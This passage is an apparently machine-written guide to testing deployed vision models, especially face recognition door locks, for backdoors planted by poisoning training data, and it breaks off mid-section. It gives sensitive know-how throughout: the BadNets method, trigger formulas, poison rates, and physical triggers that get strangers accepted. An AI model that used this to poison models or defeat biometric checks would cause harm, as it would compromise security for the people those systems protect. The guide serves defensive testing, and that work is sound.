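# Testing deployed vision models with synthetic backdoor triggers

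## What is a backdoor trigger, and how can a vision model have one?

A backdoor trigger is a fixed pattern or change that someone applies to an image to make a vision model give a particular wrong answer. It can be a sticker, a single bright pixel or a faint wave across the whole picture. A model has an injected backdoor if someone has given it a hidden response to such a pattern, usually through its training images. Without the trigger, the model works normally, so ordinary accuracy checks don't reveal the backdoor. Security teams therefore make up their own triggers, add them to images, run the images through a deployed model or a copy of it, and record the answers.

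### Image classifiers and face recognition systems

The simplest model to test in this way is an image classifier. It takes in a picture as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel (three if the picture is in colour). It then computes a probability for every class on a fixed list, such as "stop sign", "speed limit" and "warning sign", and its answer is the class with the highest probability. The computation consists of layers of arithmetic with up to millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training program adjusts the weights over many passes through a set of labelled images, until the answers match the labels as closely as possible. The developers then measure accuracy on a validation set of images they kept out of training. This procedure doesn't specify how the model should tell a stop sign from a speed-limit sign. The model can use any feature that goes along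 with the label in the training images, and backdoors depend on this.

A face recognition system is a chain of several models. *SoK* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025), a study of backdoors in complete face recognition systems, describes the usual order. A detector finds the faces in the camera picture, draws a box around each and marks landmarks such as the eyes. An alignment step, which uses geometry rather than a trained model, then rotates and scales the face until the landmarks sit in standard places. In the systems that Le Roux and colleagues built, the eyes always ended up 30% and 70% of the way across the image and a third of the way down. A model called the antispoofer then classifies the face as live or as a photo, screen or mask.

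If the face passes as live, a feature extractor turns it into an embedding, which in these systems is a list of 512 numbers that works like a position on a map. Photos of the same person should land close together and photos of different people far apart. A matcher then measures the distance between the new embedding and one the system stored when the person enrolled. The system declares a match if the distance is no greater than a set threshold.

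One could also build face recognition as an ordinary classifier with one class for each employee, as much of the research on backdoors has done. Such a closed-set system can only output names from its list, and it has to be retrained to add a new employee. In open-set recognition, the people at the camera were never in the training data. The extractor has learned from other people's faces how to tell faces apart in general, so enrolling somebody requires only a stored embedding, with no further training. Le Roux and colleagues consider the closed-set studies unrealistic for this reason. An open-set extractor also has no "Alice" output for an attacker to target, so the attacker has to distort the distances between embeddings instead.

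Open-set systems can also accept a stranger. Closed-set systems assume that everyone who turns up is already on the list, so Grother, Micheals and Phillips (2003) treat them as the special case in which false acceptance does not arise. The false acceptance rate is the share of non-matching pairs (photos of two different people) that the system wrongly accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of matching pairs that it wrongly rejects. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests commercial face recognition algorithms, prefers the terms false match rate and false non-match rate for single comparisons. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) reserves "accept" and "reject" for transactions in which a person may try several times, a distinction that papers on backdoors mostly ignore.

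A stricter threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate. An algorithm from Iris ID ranked 112th of more than 350 in one category of NIST's tests. According to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, it had a false non-match rate of 0.0108 at a false match rate of 0.000001. At that setting, it rejected about one genuine pair in 93 and accepted one false pair in a million. A trigger that got one stranger in a hundred accepted would multiply that false match rate by ten thousand.

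### How poisoning plants a backdoor

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced the standard method in *BadNets* (2017), which NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025) lists as the first backdoor poisoning attack. Data poisoning means altering part of a training set so that the model learns something its owner did not intend. Gu and colleagues began with a small network that reads handwritten digits with 99.5% accuracy. They copied a random share of the training images, lit up one pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, gave the copies a wrong label (labelling every altered 1 as a "5", for example) and trained the network on the original and altered images together. They did this for all 90 pairings of a true digit with a wrong one. The error rate on unaltered test digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network gave the attacker's label to test digits with the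 bright pixel at least 99.9% of the time.

Stamping a trigger onto an image is simple arithmetic, and the same formula serves for poisoning a training set and for testing a finished model:

x' = (1 − m)·x + m·d

Here x is the original image, d is the pattern, and m is the mask, a grid the size of the image with a 1 wherever the trigger goes and a 0 everywhere else. The formula applies to each pixel separately. Suppose brightness goes from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The corner pixel of a digit image is black, so x = 0; the pattern there is white, so d = 255; and the trigger covers that pixel, so m = 1. The new value is (1 − 1)·0 + 1·255 = 255, which makes the pixel white. At the other 783 pixels, m = 0, so x stays unchanged.

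Le Roux and colleagues extend the formula above with a factor α that sets how strongly the pattern covers the original image. Where the mask is 1, the new pixel is α·d + (1 − α)·x. Setting α = 1 gives the earlier formula. They set α to 0.3 for a wave pattern spread over the whole face. A skin pixel of 120 under a pattern value of 220 then becomes 0.3·220 + 0.7·120 = 150, which is brighter than before but still recognisably part of a face.

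*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual explanation for why the network learns the pattern. A stamped 1 labelled "5" looks nothing like a 5. Only the bright pixel distinguishes it from the correctly labelled 1s, and a bright pixel is far easier to learn than the shape of a digit. Gu and colleagues found signs of this in their digit network, where some first-layer filters appeared to detect only the trigger.

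The same paper also tested American traffic signs, with three triggers the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. Depending on the sticker, the backdoored networks classified between 90% and 94% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean signs was 87% to 90%, close to the 90% of a network trained on clean data. Gu and colleagues also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence, though a single photograph is only an illustration. A variant in which they gave the stickered signs random wrong labels provides stronger evidence. Accuracy on signs with the yellow square fell to 1.3%, whereas the clean network scored 82% on the same signs. The sticker alone lowered the clean network's accuracy by eight points, presumably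 because it hides part of the sign, and the backdoor accounts for the rest of the drop.

The poison rate is the share of training images that the attacker has altered. The digit attack worked at 10%, but later attacks have needed much less. When Le Roux and colleagues poisoned one face extractor, a rate of 0.05% was enough for a success rate above 99%, and the backdoor failed only at 0.01%. They suspect this is because training proceeds in batches of about a thousand images. At the lowest rate, most batches contain no poisoned face, and the model forgets the trigger before the next poisoned face appears.

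Anyone who looks through the training set can spot the poisoning by its wrong labels. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this dirty-label poisoning from clean-label poisoning, in which the poisoned images keep plausible labels. In the simplest clean-label version, the attacker puts the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class. Clean-label attacks are harder to notice but typically need more poisoned images. Le Roux and colleagues used a poison rate of 5% for their main dirty-label attacks on face extractors and 30% for the clean-label ones.

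### Adversarial examples, universal perturbations and backdoors

A model that no one has tampered with can still give a wrong answer to an odd pattern. The best-known case is the adversarial example, a small and often invisible change to an image that makes the model misread it. The attacker has to compute a new change for each image. Gu and colleagues describe such inputs as bugs in untampered models.

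A universal adversarial perturbation is a single pattern that works on most images, again with an honest model. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, define it as a pattern v that meets two conditions:

‖v‖ ≤ ξ  and  P( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ

The first condition keeps the size of the pattern v below a limit ξ. The second requires k(x), the label the model gives to image x, to change for at least a share 1 − δ of all images. To find such a pattern, the algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through a sample of images one at a time. If v does not yet change an image's label, the algorithm finds the smallest extra change that does, adds it to v, and shrinks v if it has grown past the limit. It repeats these passes through the sample until v changes enough of the labels. With each pixel allowed to change by at most 10 brightness steps, the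 patterns changed the labels of 78% to 94% of 50,000 new photographs, depending on which of six networks was attacked. A pattern computed for one of the networks, VGG-19, also changed more than half of the labels on each of the other five.

An attacker computes a universal perturbation to fit an existing model. To inject a backdoor, the attacker first chooses any pattern, such as a flower, and training then makes the model respond to it. The attacker usually also chooses which wrong answer the model gives, whereas the patterns of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues pushed images towards a few dominant labels that nobody had selected. Gu and colleagues argue that backdoors would remain a threat even if researchers found a way to prevent adversarial examples, because neural networks are meant to detect properties of images and treat images differently depending on those properties.

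It can be hard to tell from a model's outputs alone whether a backdoor was planted or is natural, meaning that it arose in training that nobody tampered with. Suppose a tester stamps a pattern on a thousand images and gets the same wrong label for nine hundred of them. The tester cannot tell from that result alone which kind of backdoor the model has.

### Attacks on face matching

In a one-to-one attack, the backdoored model matches a specific attacker to a specific victim. In an all-to-one attack, an insider enrols while wearing the trigger, and the system then matches anyone wearing the same trigger to the insider. In a master-face attack, a single face matches many enrolled people who wore nothing unusual when they enrolled.

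Master faces have also been studied apart from backdoors. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026) formally defines the master face as the candidate face whose embedding lies within the matching threshold of the largest number of faces in a database. Opinions differ on how dangerous these faces are to systems without a backdoor. In *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues (2021) generated some, suspected that they come from crowded regions of the embedding space, and judged them an actual threat. According to the 2026 paper, impersonation with the earlier master faces did no better than the baseline set by the false match rate, which is roughly what an attacker could expect from trying ordinary faces. Planting a master face by poisoning has also proved much harder than planting an all-to-one backdoor, although the all-to-one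 attack needs an accomplice.

### Who could plant a backdoor

A backdoor attack requires putting the backdoor into the model and presenting the trigger to the camera. NIST notes that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control over both the training data and the data the model receives in use.

A data supplier has the least power to plant a backdoor, because it controls only some of the images, and perhaps their labels, and has no say in the training. But Goldblum and colleagues point out that when developers gather images from the web automatically, the supplier may be an anonymous stranger. A training contractor has far more control. In the outsourcing arrangement that Gu and colleagues describe, the customer sends the contractor a network design and a set of images and gets finished weights back. The contractor can add images, change the training settings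 or write weights in by hand. The customer checks only the accuracy on held-out images, and a well-made backdoored model passes that check.

An attacker can publish a backdoored pretrained model without ever dealing with the victim. Developers download pretrained models and retrain part of them for their own purposes. Gu and colleagues imitated this by taking a backdoored network for American signs and retraining its last three layers on clean Swedish signs. The new network correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs and 61.6% of those with the trigger, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a counterpart without the backdoor. The backdoor had survived, though it was much weaker than in the American network. How much survives depends on how much the developer retrains. Goldblum and colleagues report that retraining every layer almost completely removes a basic backdoor, and that attackers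 have responded by designing triggers that survive retraining.

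## What kinds of trigger test are there, and what can each one show?

Suppose an office has a face recognition lock on its front door. The company bought the lock's embedding model from a supplier, which delivered the finished weights but not the training images. Employees enrol by having their picture taken, and the door opens for anyone whose embedding is close enough to an enrolled one. The company faces a common risk that somebody at the supplier, or somebody who slipped images into the supplier's training set, has given the model a backdoor.

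The office could run three kinds of test. In a stamped-trigger test, the tester adds ready-made triggers to photos and records the unchanged model's outputs. In a planted-backdoor test, the tester trains an isolated copy of the system on poisoned data to see whether this creates a backdoor and whether the usual checks detect it. In a trigger search, a program uses the model's weights to compute a pattern that acts as a trigger.

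### Stamping triggers onto images

To run a stamped-trigger test, a tester only needs to put images into the model and read its answers. If the model controls a door lock, the test shows only whether the door opens for a stranger wearing a particular sticker.

The tester runs a set of ordinary photos through the model, then stamps the trigger on the same photos and runs them again. Any pattern hides part of the picture, so the tester also runs the photos with a harmless pattern of the same size in the same place, for comparison. With an image classifier, the tester counts how often the target label comes up. An embedding model has no labels, so the tester stamps the trigger on photos of two different people and checks whether they now match, which imitates an all-to-one attack. To imitate a master-face attack, the tester stamps only one of the two photos.

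The test gives many results for little effort, because the tester can compare every photo with every other. Le Roux and colleagues used 2,048 photos, eight for each of 256 people, which gave them 2,088,960 pairs of photos showing different people. A tester who has only the installed lock must stand in front of it for every attempt, and will collect far fewer results.

A negative result is weak evidence that a model has no hidden backdoor. A clean model has not been trained to link an arbitrary pattern to a particular answer, and a backdoored model has learned such a link only for the attacker's pattern and perhaps similar ones. In *Beyond Native Success*, Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026) measured the difference between clean and backdoored models on CLIP, which has one part that turns images into embeddings and another that does the same for captions. They replaced the image part of three backdoored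 models with a clean one and showed both versions the same triggered images. The models gave the attacker's answer more than 99.9% of the time with the poisoned image part and about 10% of the time with the clean one, which is the rate expected from guessing among the ten possible answers.

If the office tries a hundred stickers of its own design and the door stays shut, the model may be clean, or it may have a backdoor for some other sticker. Some made-up numbers show how little the office has learned. Say it puts the chance of a backdoor at 5%, and the chance that its hundred stickers would set off such a backdoor at 1%. Assume also that a clean model never responds. After the negative result, the probability of a backdoor is

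(0.05 × 0.99) / (0.05 × 0.99 + 0.95) ≈ 0.0495

or 4.95%. The test is worth much more if the tester has a lead, such as an odd sticker that keeps turning up in the supplier's training images. If that lead gave a 90% chance of hitting on the trigger, the same negative result would bring the probability down to about 0.5%.

Even the right pattern can fail to set off a backdoor that has extra conditions. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US research programme TrojAI, describes backdoors that work only on one class of object, only if the trigger is in a certain part of the image, or only if it has a certain colour. One of the CLIP backdoors that Xiang and colleagues examined needed a specially trained text prompt as well as the image trigger. The attack always succeeded with both but did no better than chance with the trigger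 alone.

In theory, a supplier can make a backdoor that no amount of querying will reveal. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a contractor to train its loan-approval model. The dishonest contractor then charges customers to tell them which small details of their application to change, such as the last digits of the amount, to get the loan approved. The backdoor uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The paper proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. Seeing some doctored applications doesn't help anyone doctor a new one either, so this backdoor has no fixed pattern for a tester to copy.

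A positive result is more useful because it shows that the pattern works on this model, but it doesn't show that anyone tampered with the model. In one of the systems that Le Roux and colleagues built, when two different people both had a small random patch on their faces, a clean extractor matched 2.9% of the pairs, and an extractor with a backdoor for a similar patch matched 97.8%. With a sine wave across the whole face, the clean extractor matched 89.6% of the pairs and the backdoored one matched 95.3%. The comparison is rough, since the clean figures come from pictures of spoofed faces and the backdoored ones from pictures of live faces. Still, a tester who saw only the 95.3% might well blame the supplier for behavior that a clean model also shows.

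### Planting a backdoor in a copy

A planted-backdoor test shows what would have happened if someone had poisoned the training data. It requires the training images, the training code and hardware to run the training. The office has none of these, so only the supplier can run the test on the real training process. The office could hire someone to train a stand-in model on public face images, but the result would apply to the lock only as far as the stand-in resembles the supplier's model.

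To run this test, Le Roux and colleagues first trained clean extractors for 120 passes through a public set of face images. They then poisoned part of that set and trained the extractors on it for another 70 passes. They tested the new extractors on seven sets of ordinary faces, where a buyer would check for problems, and measured how often the extractors matched two different people with the trigger. Finally, they put each extractor into a complete system with a detector and an antispoofer and recorded the survival rate, which is the share of triggered attempts that get through every stage.

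They also tested a defence. In their experiments, a network trained from scratch usually learned to recognise the poisoned identity faster than the real people. So every 500 batches, the training program dropped the identity the network recognised best, until it had dropped ten. This removed the poisoned identity early in training, along with nine unpoisoned ones, and the backdoor faded. A supplier could use a planted-backdoor test in the same way to check whether its own safeguards work.

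This test takes far more computing power than stamping. Le Roux and colleagues trained their extractors on four Nvidia H100 data-centre processors, and each combination of network, trigger and labelling method needed its own training run. They left out systems with two backdoored models because the number of combinations would have grown too large.

If the backdoor works and the checks miss it, the supplier knows that its process is open to this attack, but not whether anyone has carried it out. The tester put the backdoor into the copy, so finding it there gives no evidence about the weights in the lock.

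A failed attempt to plant a backdoor is hard to interpret, because a small change in the settings can reverse the result. Le Roux and colleagues used a faint wave over the face as a trigger to make a face detector report the eyes, nose and mouth as if the face had been rotated by 30 degrees. In one detector, the attack succeeded 0.6% of the time when the wave's opacity was 16%, and 97.5% of the time when it was 30%. In a detector built on a different network, it succeeded 87.3% of the time even at 16% opacity. A tester who had tried only the fainter wave on the first detector would have called the process safe. The poison rate matters just as much, as the experiments with very low rates described earlier showed.

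The kind of model matters too. Le Roux and colleagues never got a master-face backdoor to succeed more than 15.2% of the time. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that Guo and colleagues got above 90% with a poison rate of 1%. Their network took in two photos at once and classified them as showing the same person or not, and their attacker was assumed to control the whole training process. A negative result therefore applies only to the training process, trigger and kind of attacker tested. It also counts only if the copy still does its ordinary job. Two of the extractors that Le Roux and colleagues trained never learned to recognise ordinary faces properly, and a tester can't learn much about a working model from runs like that.

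### Searching the weights for a trigger

A trigger search tests the weights installed in the lock. It checks whether any pattern of a given form, such as a small patch, would make different people match. The tester needs a copy of the weights and a few clean photos. Some methods need only queries, but a great many of them. The office's ability to run the search depends on whether the supplier provided the weights in readable form or sealed them inside the device.

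The tester first chooses the form of the trigger and the wrong answer it should cause. A program then stamps a random pattern on a set of photos and uses the model's weights to calculate how each pixel of the pattern should change to make the wrong answer more likely. It adjusts the pattern slightly and repeats the process many times, usually with a penalty that keeps the pattern small. The tester then tries the finished pattern on photos that the program hasn't used.

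With a classifier, the program has to do this for every label. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues) gives the example of a face recognition model that identifies anyone as Bill Gates if a certain symbol is in the picture. A tester who doesn't know the target has to search for a pattern for each person the model can identify, then check whether any of the patterns is suspiciously small. The search takes longer as the number of labels grows. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) reports that it could take several days for some networks, though it also covers a method that searches for all labels at once. For the lock's embedding model, the program would instead have to look for a pattern that brings the embeddings of different people together.

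That kind of search can succeed on a clean model. Le Roux and colleagues tested a wearable mask whose pattern a program had computed for this purpose, using clean extractors. On a different clean extractor, the mask made 97.1% of pairs of different people match, counting only faces that got past the detector and the antispoofer. Clean classifiers have the same weakness. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 normally trained models from the internet and found at least one natural backdoor in each.

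If the search finds a pattern that opens the door, the office has a security problem but no proof that the supplier did anything wrong. The sensible next step is to print the pattern and hold it in front of the camera. This is a stamped-trigger test with a much better choice of trigger. To judge whether someone planted the backdoor, the tester would need to know what the same search finds in clean models of the same type.

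A negative result from a search is stronger evidence than a negative result from stamping, because the program uses the model's weights to guide it through a whole family of patterns. But it can miss triggers outside that family. Wang, Mei and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that existing methods assumed a fixed pattern of pixels and failed on models whose trigger was a change of style over the whole image. Tao and colleagues found 315 natural backdoors in their 56 models with searches that covered several forms of trigger, while existing scanners found at most 65.

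Access to the weights doesn't guarantee that a search will succeed, either. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a backdoor that nobody can feasibly detect, even with the full weights and the training data. The dishonest trainer follows the prescribed method exactly and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Their proof covers two simple types of model and leaves open whether the same is possible for other popular training methods, so it may not apply to a deep network like the one in the lock. But it does show that no feasible search can be guaranteed to find every backdoor in every type of model.

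### How TrojAI built its test sets

To learn how far to trust a trigger search, testers have to run it on many models and know which ones have backdoors. The TrojAI programme made this possible on a large scale. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, announced the programme in 2019, and NIST ran much of the testing. The programme's web page, *TrojAI*, gives the example of a model that tells soldiers from civilians by their clothing, with a backdoor that makes it classify anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian. IARPA wanted software that would find such backdoors in finished models before deployment.

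TrojAI assumed a buyer who, much like the office with the lock, receives a finished model and knows little or nothing about how the seller trained it. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) divides the testers' job into making reference sets of models and running a contest in which detection software has to sort models that its developers have never seen.

Over the whole programme, the testers trained 19,264 models for the reference sets and gave about half of them backdoors. In the early rounds, the models classified made-up traffic signs. A program pasted a sign onto a photo of a street, and for the poisoned models it added a coloured polygon to some of the images and changed their labels. The backdoor was meant to work on only one type of sign, so the testers also put polygons on other types and left those labels correct. Otherwise, a model might have learned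 to give the target label to any sign with a polygon.

The testers tried to keep the contest from being too easy or misleading. Where they could, they trained each model from its own random starting point. If they had made all the models by retraining one parent, a detector could have looked for odd changes from the parent, which a buyer usually can't do. They also required high accuracy and trained the models to resist adversarial examples, because detectors tended to mistake ordinary errors for backdoors. But Reese and colleagues say such false alarms remained a problem throughout the programme.

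Each round normally had three sets of models. In June 2020, for example, the testers published 1,000 models for developers to practise on and kept back 100 for the contest and another 100 in reserve. NIST's *Round 3 Test Dataset* contains 288 sign classifiers, half of them poisoned. Developers never received the contest models during a round. They sent in their software, and NIST ran it on its own machines and posted the scores. If NIST had handed out the models, a team could have examined them by hand, and the score would have measured the team's skill as well as the software's.

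Even though the test models were secret, teams could still overfit, which here means tuning a detector to one particular set of models. A team could submit about twice a day and slowly adapt its detector by keeping whatever raised its score. The reserve set was meant to expose this, since a detector adapted to the contest models would do worse on fresh ones. In later rounds the testers published fewer practice models, sometimes only one clean and one poisoned, which is closer to what a buyer has. The even split between clean and poisoned models is less realistic, because few buyers would expect half of the models on offer to have backdoors. If backdoors are rarer, a larger share of a detector's alarms will be false.

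### Permission, consent and clean-up

All of these tests involve trying to fool a security system or making a model that someone else could misuse, so the tester should first get written permission from the lock's owner. If the purchase contract restricts copying or analysis of the model, the tester should also get written permission from the supplier. The permission should list the devices and models the tester may use, the dates of the tests, and who will see the results. An employee who tapes a sticker to their face to test the lock without this permission is not protected, even if the lock turns out to be faulty.

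Testers need consent from the people whose face images they use. Even a small test can involve a lot of personal data. To test a sticky note as a trigger, Le Roux and colleagues collected face images of ten people nine times over two days. Volunteers should know that the tester will use their faces to attack a recognition system, how long the tester will keep the pictures, and how to withdraw. Many public datasets lack this consent because they consist of photos from the web, and nobody asked the people in them.

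The tester should work on a copy of the system that isn't connected to the door. NIST's setup for TrojAI is a good model. It ran each piece of submitted software in a virtual machine, a simulated computer walled off from the real one, and disconnected it from the internet during the run. For a planted-backdoor test, the isolated machine should also have no access to where the company or the supplier stores the models it uses. Otherwise a colleague could find the poisoned copy there and install it without noticing anything wrong.

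The tester should destroy the poisoned models when the work is done, along with backups, versions saved partway through training, and the poisoned images, which someone could use to plant the backdoor again. If the test involved enrolling someone with a trigger on the real lock, the tester has to delete that enrolment too, or the lock may keep admitting anyone who wears the same sticker. TrojAI published many of its poisoned models so that other researchers could test detectors on them. That was reasonable for classifiers of made-up traffic signs, but a poisoned copy of a working face recognition model is far more dangerous to keep.

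## Which triggers should be tested, and do they work in front of a camera?

Testers can't try every possible trigger, so they pick a few from each of several families. The triggers in these families differ in how much of the image they change and in whether someone could present them to a real camera. A visitor can wear a sticker in front of an office door camera, but a faint distortion of every pixel is useful only to someone who can edit the picture before the model receives it, for example by uploading a doctored photo to an online identity check.

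### Families of trigger

Small patches are the oldest type of trigger and the easiest to make into physical objects. On face images 112 pixels square, Le Roux and colleagues put a patch of random pixels, 15 pixels wide, in the bottom right corner, covering 1.8% of the image. Testing with a patch shows whether training will let one small detail outweigh the rest of the picture. Testers can also compute the pattern. For antispoofers, Le Roux and colleagues optimised one patch to excite a single neuron near the end of the network. It worked when the antispoofer was tested alone but hardly ever in a complete system, probably because face alignment damages the finely tuned pattern.

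A blended trigger is a second picture laid faintly over the whole photo, using the opacity factor α described earlier. It tests whether a model will learn a weak signal that has no particular place. The sine wave is a more regular version of the same idea. In its usual form, the pixels in column j of an image W pixels wide become brighter or darker by

Δ·sin(2πfj/W)

where Δ is the strength of the wave and f is the number of complete waves across the image. Le Roux and colleagues set f to 6. A face 112 pixels wide then gets six light and six dark bands, each about nine pixels wide. Covering one corner of the face leaves most of the pattern in place. This family especially needs a comparison with a clean model because, as described above, the wave can make clean extractors match strangers too.

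A warping trigger shifts the picture's existing pixels slightly, as if the photo were printed on rubber and gently stretched. In the best-known attack of this kind, WaNet, a tenth of the training images get the warp and the target label. Another fifth get the warp plus random noise and keep their correct labels, presumably so that the model learns to respond to one exact warp and ignore other distortions. Related attacks use a neural network to hide a short text string in each image as an invisible pattern that differs from image to image.

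Filters change the colour, smoothness or style of the whole picture. Their effect depends on what is in the photo, so the model has to learn the look of the filter instead of memorising fixed pixel values. *FaceHack* (Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos, 2020) tested four FaceApp photo filters on a classifier of ten celebrities. The filters changed 78% to 88% of each image, yet the results scored 92% to 97% similar to the originals on two standard measures for finding near-duplicate pictures. At a poison rate of 15%, the backdoor worked on 95% of test photos with the younger-face filter, 89% with an artificial smile, 85% with the older-face filter and 68% with make-up. The make-up filter brightens the face and colours the lips, which makes it the closest of the four to a plain colour filter.

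The last family of triggers consists of things a person can wear or do, such as glasses, a bandana, real make-up or a facial expression. Border staff can ask a traveller to take off sunglasses, but they can't realistically forbid all facial expressions. Sarkar and colleagues therefore also tested real expressions, using photos of ten other people. With half of the training images poisoned, a smile worked on 90% of test photos, a slightly open mouth on 80%, raised eyebrows on 70% and narrowed eyes on 60%. Each figure comes from only ten photos, so one photo changes it by ten percentage points. A smile would also be a risky choice for an attacker, because honest people smile at cameras and would keep setting off the backdoor. The experiment doesn't show how often that would happen, because its ordinary photos had neutral expressions.

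For a door lock, it makes sense to test worn objects, printed patches and facial expressions first. Waves, warps and filters matter more for systems that accept uploaded photos.

### How size, position, colour and poison rate affect a patch

Even within one family, the tester has to choose a trigger's size, position and colour. Abad, Xu and colleagues (2023) varied these together in *A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Trigger Characteristics in Image Classification* to see which mattered most. They took four standard networks already trained on a large photo collection and, as many developers do, retrained only the final layers, in this case on poisoned data. They had to retrain more layers in one of the networks, AlexNet, because otherwise the backdoor almost never worked.

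They used three sets of images: handwritten digits, photos of ten kinds of object, and photos of 200 kinds of object. The trigger was a square patch whose sides measured 4%, 6% or 8% of the image's width and height. They placed it in one of the four corners or in the middle, made it black, white or green, and poisoned 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% of the training images. They repeated every combination five times, which comes to about ten thousand backdoored models. (The paper gives totals of 11,120 and 10,800 in different places, while the settings it lists multiply out to 9,920.)

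Patch size mattered more than the poison rate. With AlexNet on the digits, the two smaller patches succeeded about 10% of the time, which is roughly the share of test images already in the target class. The largest patch succeeded up to 80% of the time. In one setting with a poison rate of 1%, enlarging the patch from 6% to 8% raised the success rate on ResNet from 40% to more than 90%. Even the largest patch covers only 0.64% of the image. With a patch that large, raising the poison rate often made little difference, but with a small patch it could determine whether the attack worked.

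No patch position worked best on all three image sets. On the digits and the ten kinds of object, small patches worked better in the corners than in the middle. On the 200 kinds of object, patches mostly failed in the corners but worked in the middle. Abad and colleagues suggest that the objects in that set are often off-centre, which would explain the difference. A tester who had tried only corners there would have wrongly concluded that the training process resisted backdoors.

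How well a colour worked depended on the background. Black patches in the corners of the digit images did little because those corners are already black, while white patches worked. On the third set, a corner patch that otherwise had almost no effect reached a success rate of up to 40% when it was both green and large. The best colour changes with the position and the images, so a tester can't find the best patch by choosing the colour first and then the position.

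Abad and colleagues also tried WaNet's warp and a hidden-pattern trigger on the two sets of photos. At a poison rate of 2%, the patch's success rate was 99%, the hidden pattern's was at most 90% and the warp's was at most 59%. At 0.5%, the hidden pattern reached at most 50% and the warp 12%. An attacker who wants an invisible trigger therefore has to poison more images, at least when the developer retrains only part of a network.

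### From the screen to the camera

In these experiments, a program pasted the patch onto each image with the same pixels in the same place. In front of a camera, the trigger's size in the image varies with distance, its colour with the lighting and its angle with the tilt of the head. A face recognition system then crops and rotates the picture.

One easy check is to print the triggered images and photograph the prints. *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) did this with a dog-breed classifier. A black-and-white grid patch worked on 99.6% of the digital images but on none of the photographed prints. The success rate fell from 97% to 26% for a blended picture and from 84% to 10% for a sine wave. The percentages are consistent with a test set of only 42 photos, but a fall from nearly all to none is too large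 to attribute to chance.

Training on photos of a real object can produce a much more robust trigger. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, recruited ten volunteers and photographed them with a phone, indoors and outdoors, with and without seven cheap objects as triggers. This gave them 535 ordinary photos and 2,670 with a trigger. They retrained the last layers of three existing face recognition networks to tell the ten people apart. A quarter of the training images showed the trigger and were labeled as the target person. They tested the networks on trigger photos held out from training.

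The table gives the average percentage of these photos that each network assigned to the target person. Each of the ten volunteers took a turn as the target.

| Object | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean network) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Coloured dot stickers | 100 | 98 | 96 |
| Sunglasses | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| Temporary tattoo, outline | 99 | 99 | 95 |
| Temporary tattoo, filled in | 99 | 99 | 95 |
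| White tape | 98 | 95 | 81 |
| Bandana | 98 | 99 | 98 |
| Clip-on earrings | 69 | 58 | 85 |

The 10% in the first row is expected, since there are ten people and each is the target once. Six objects worked nearly every time, apart from white tape on DenseNet. Blurring, compressing or adding noise to the test photos had little effect on the success rate of the larger objects, the sunglasses and the bandana. For some of the smaller objects, the success rate fell as the picture got worse, but the network also got worse at recognising anyone.

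Earrings also damaged ordinary recognition. After training with them, DenseNet correctly identified only 63% of clean photos, so its 85% success rate is of little use to an attacker. The two tattoos were about as small as the earrings and worked well, so size probably didn't explain the earrings' poor results. Wenger and colleagues suspected their position. Heat maps showed that the parts of the image that most affected the answer lay on the face, even when the person wore earrings. The researchers then moved the earring with image-editing software and trained new networks for each position. Success fell as the earring moved away from the centre of the face, and it worked 99% of the time on the face but 69% off it. Moving the other triggers off the face also lowered their success rates, from 99% to 81% for sunglasses and from 98% to 72% for the bandana.

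An aligned face image leaves even less room for earrings. In the systems of Le Roux and colleagues, the distance between the eyes is 40% of the image's width. An adult's pupils are about 63 millimetres apart, so the image covers a strip about 16 centimetres wide, which is barely wider than the head. A hanging earring is therefore at the very edge of the image or outside it.

The high success rates for the other six objects come from tests that favoured the attacker. The networks chose among only ten people, the attacker controlled a quarter of the training set, and the test photos showed the same volunteers with the same objects as the training photos. When Wenger and colleagues added 65 public figures whose photos the attacker could not tamper with, and made one of them the target, the success rate fell to 68% for white tape and 85% for the dots. The other four objects still worked at least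 97% of the time.

### When the trigger isn't quite the same

An attacker can rarely show the camera the exact trigger that the model learned. Pasquini and Böhme (2020), in *Trembling triggers*, measured how much this mismatch matters. They used a backdoored face classifier, released by other researchers, that was trained to recognize 2,622 people. Its trigger is a square pattern in a fixed place. With the original trigger, the classifier gave the attacker's answer for 89% of photos of those people and for almost all photos of anyone else. Pasquini and Böhme then altered the trigger in many ways before pasting it in, increasing each change in small steps from slight to severe.

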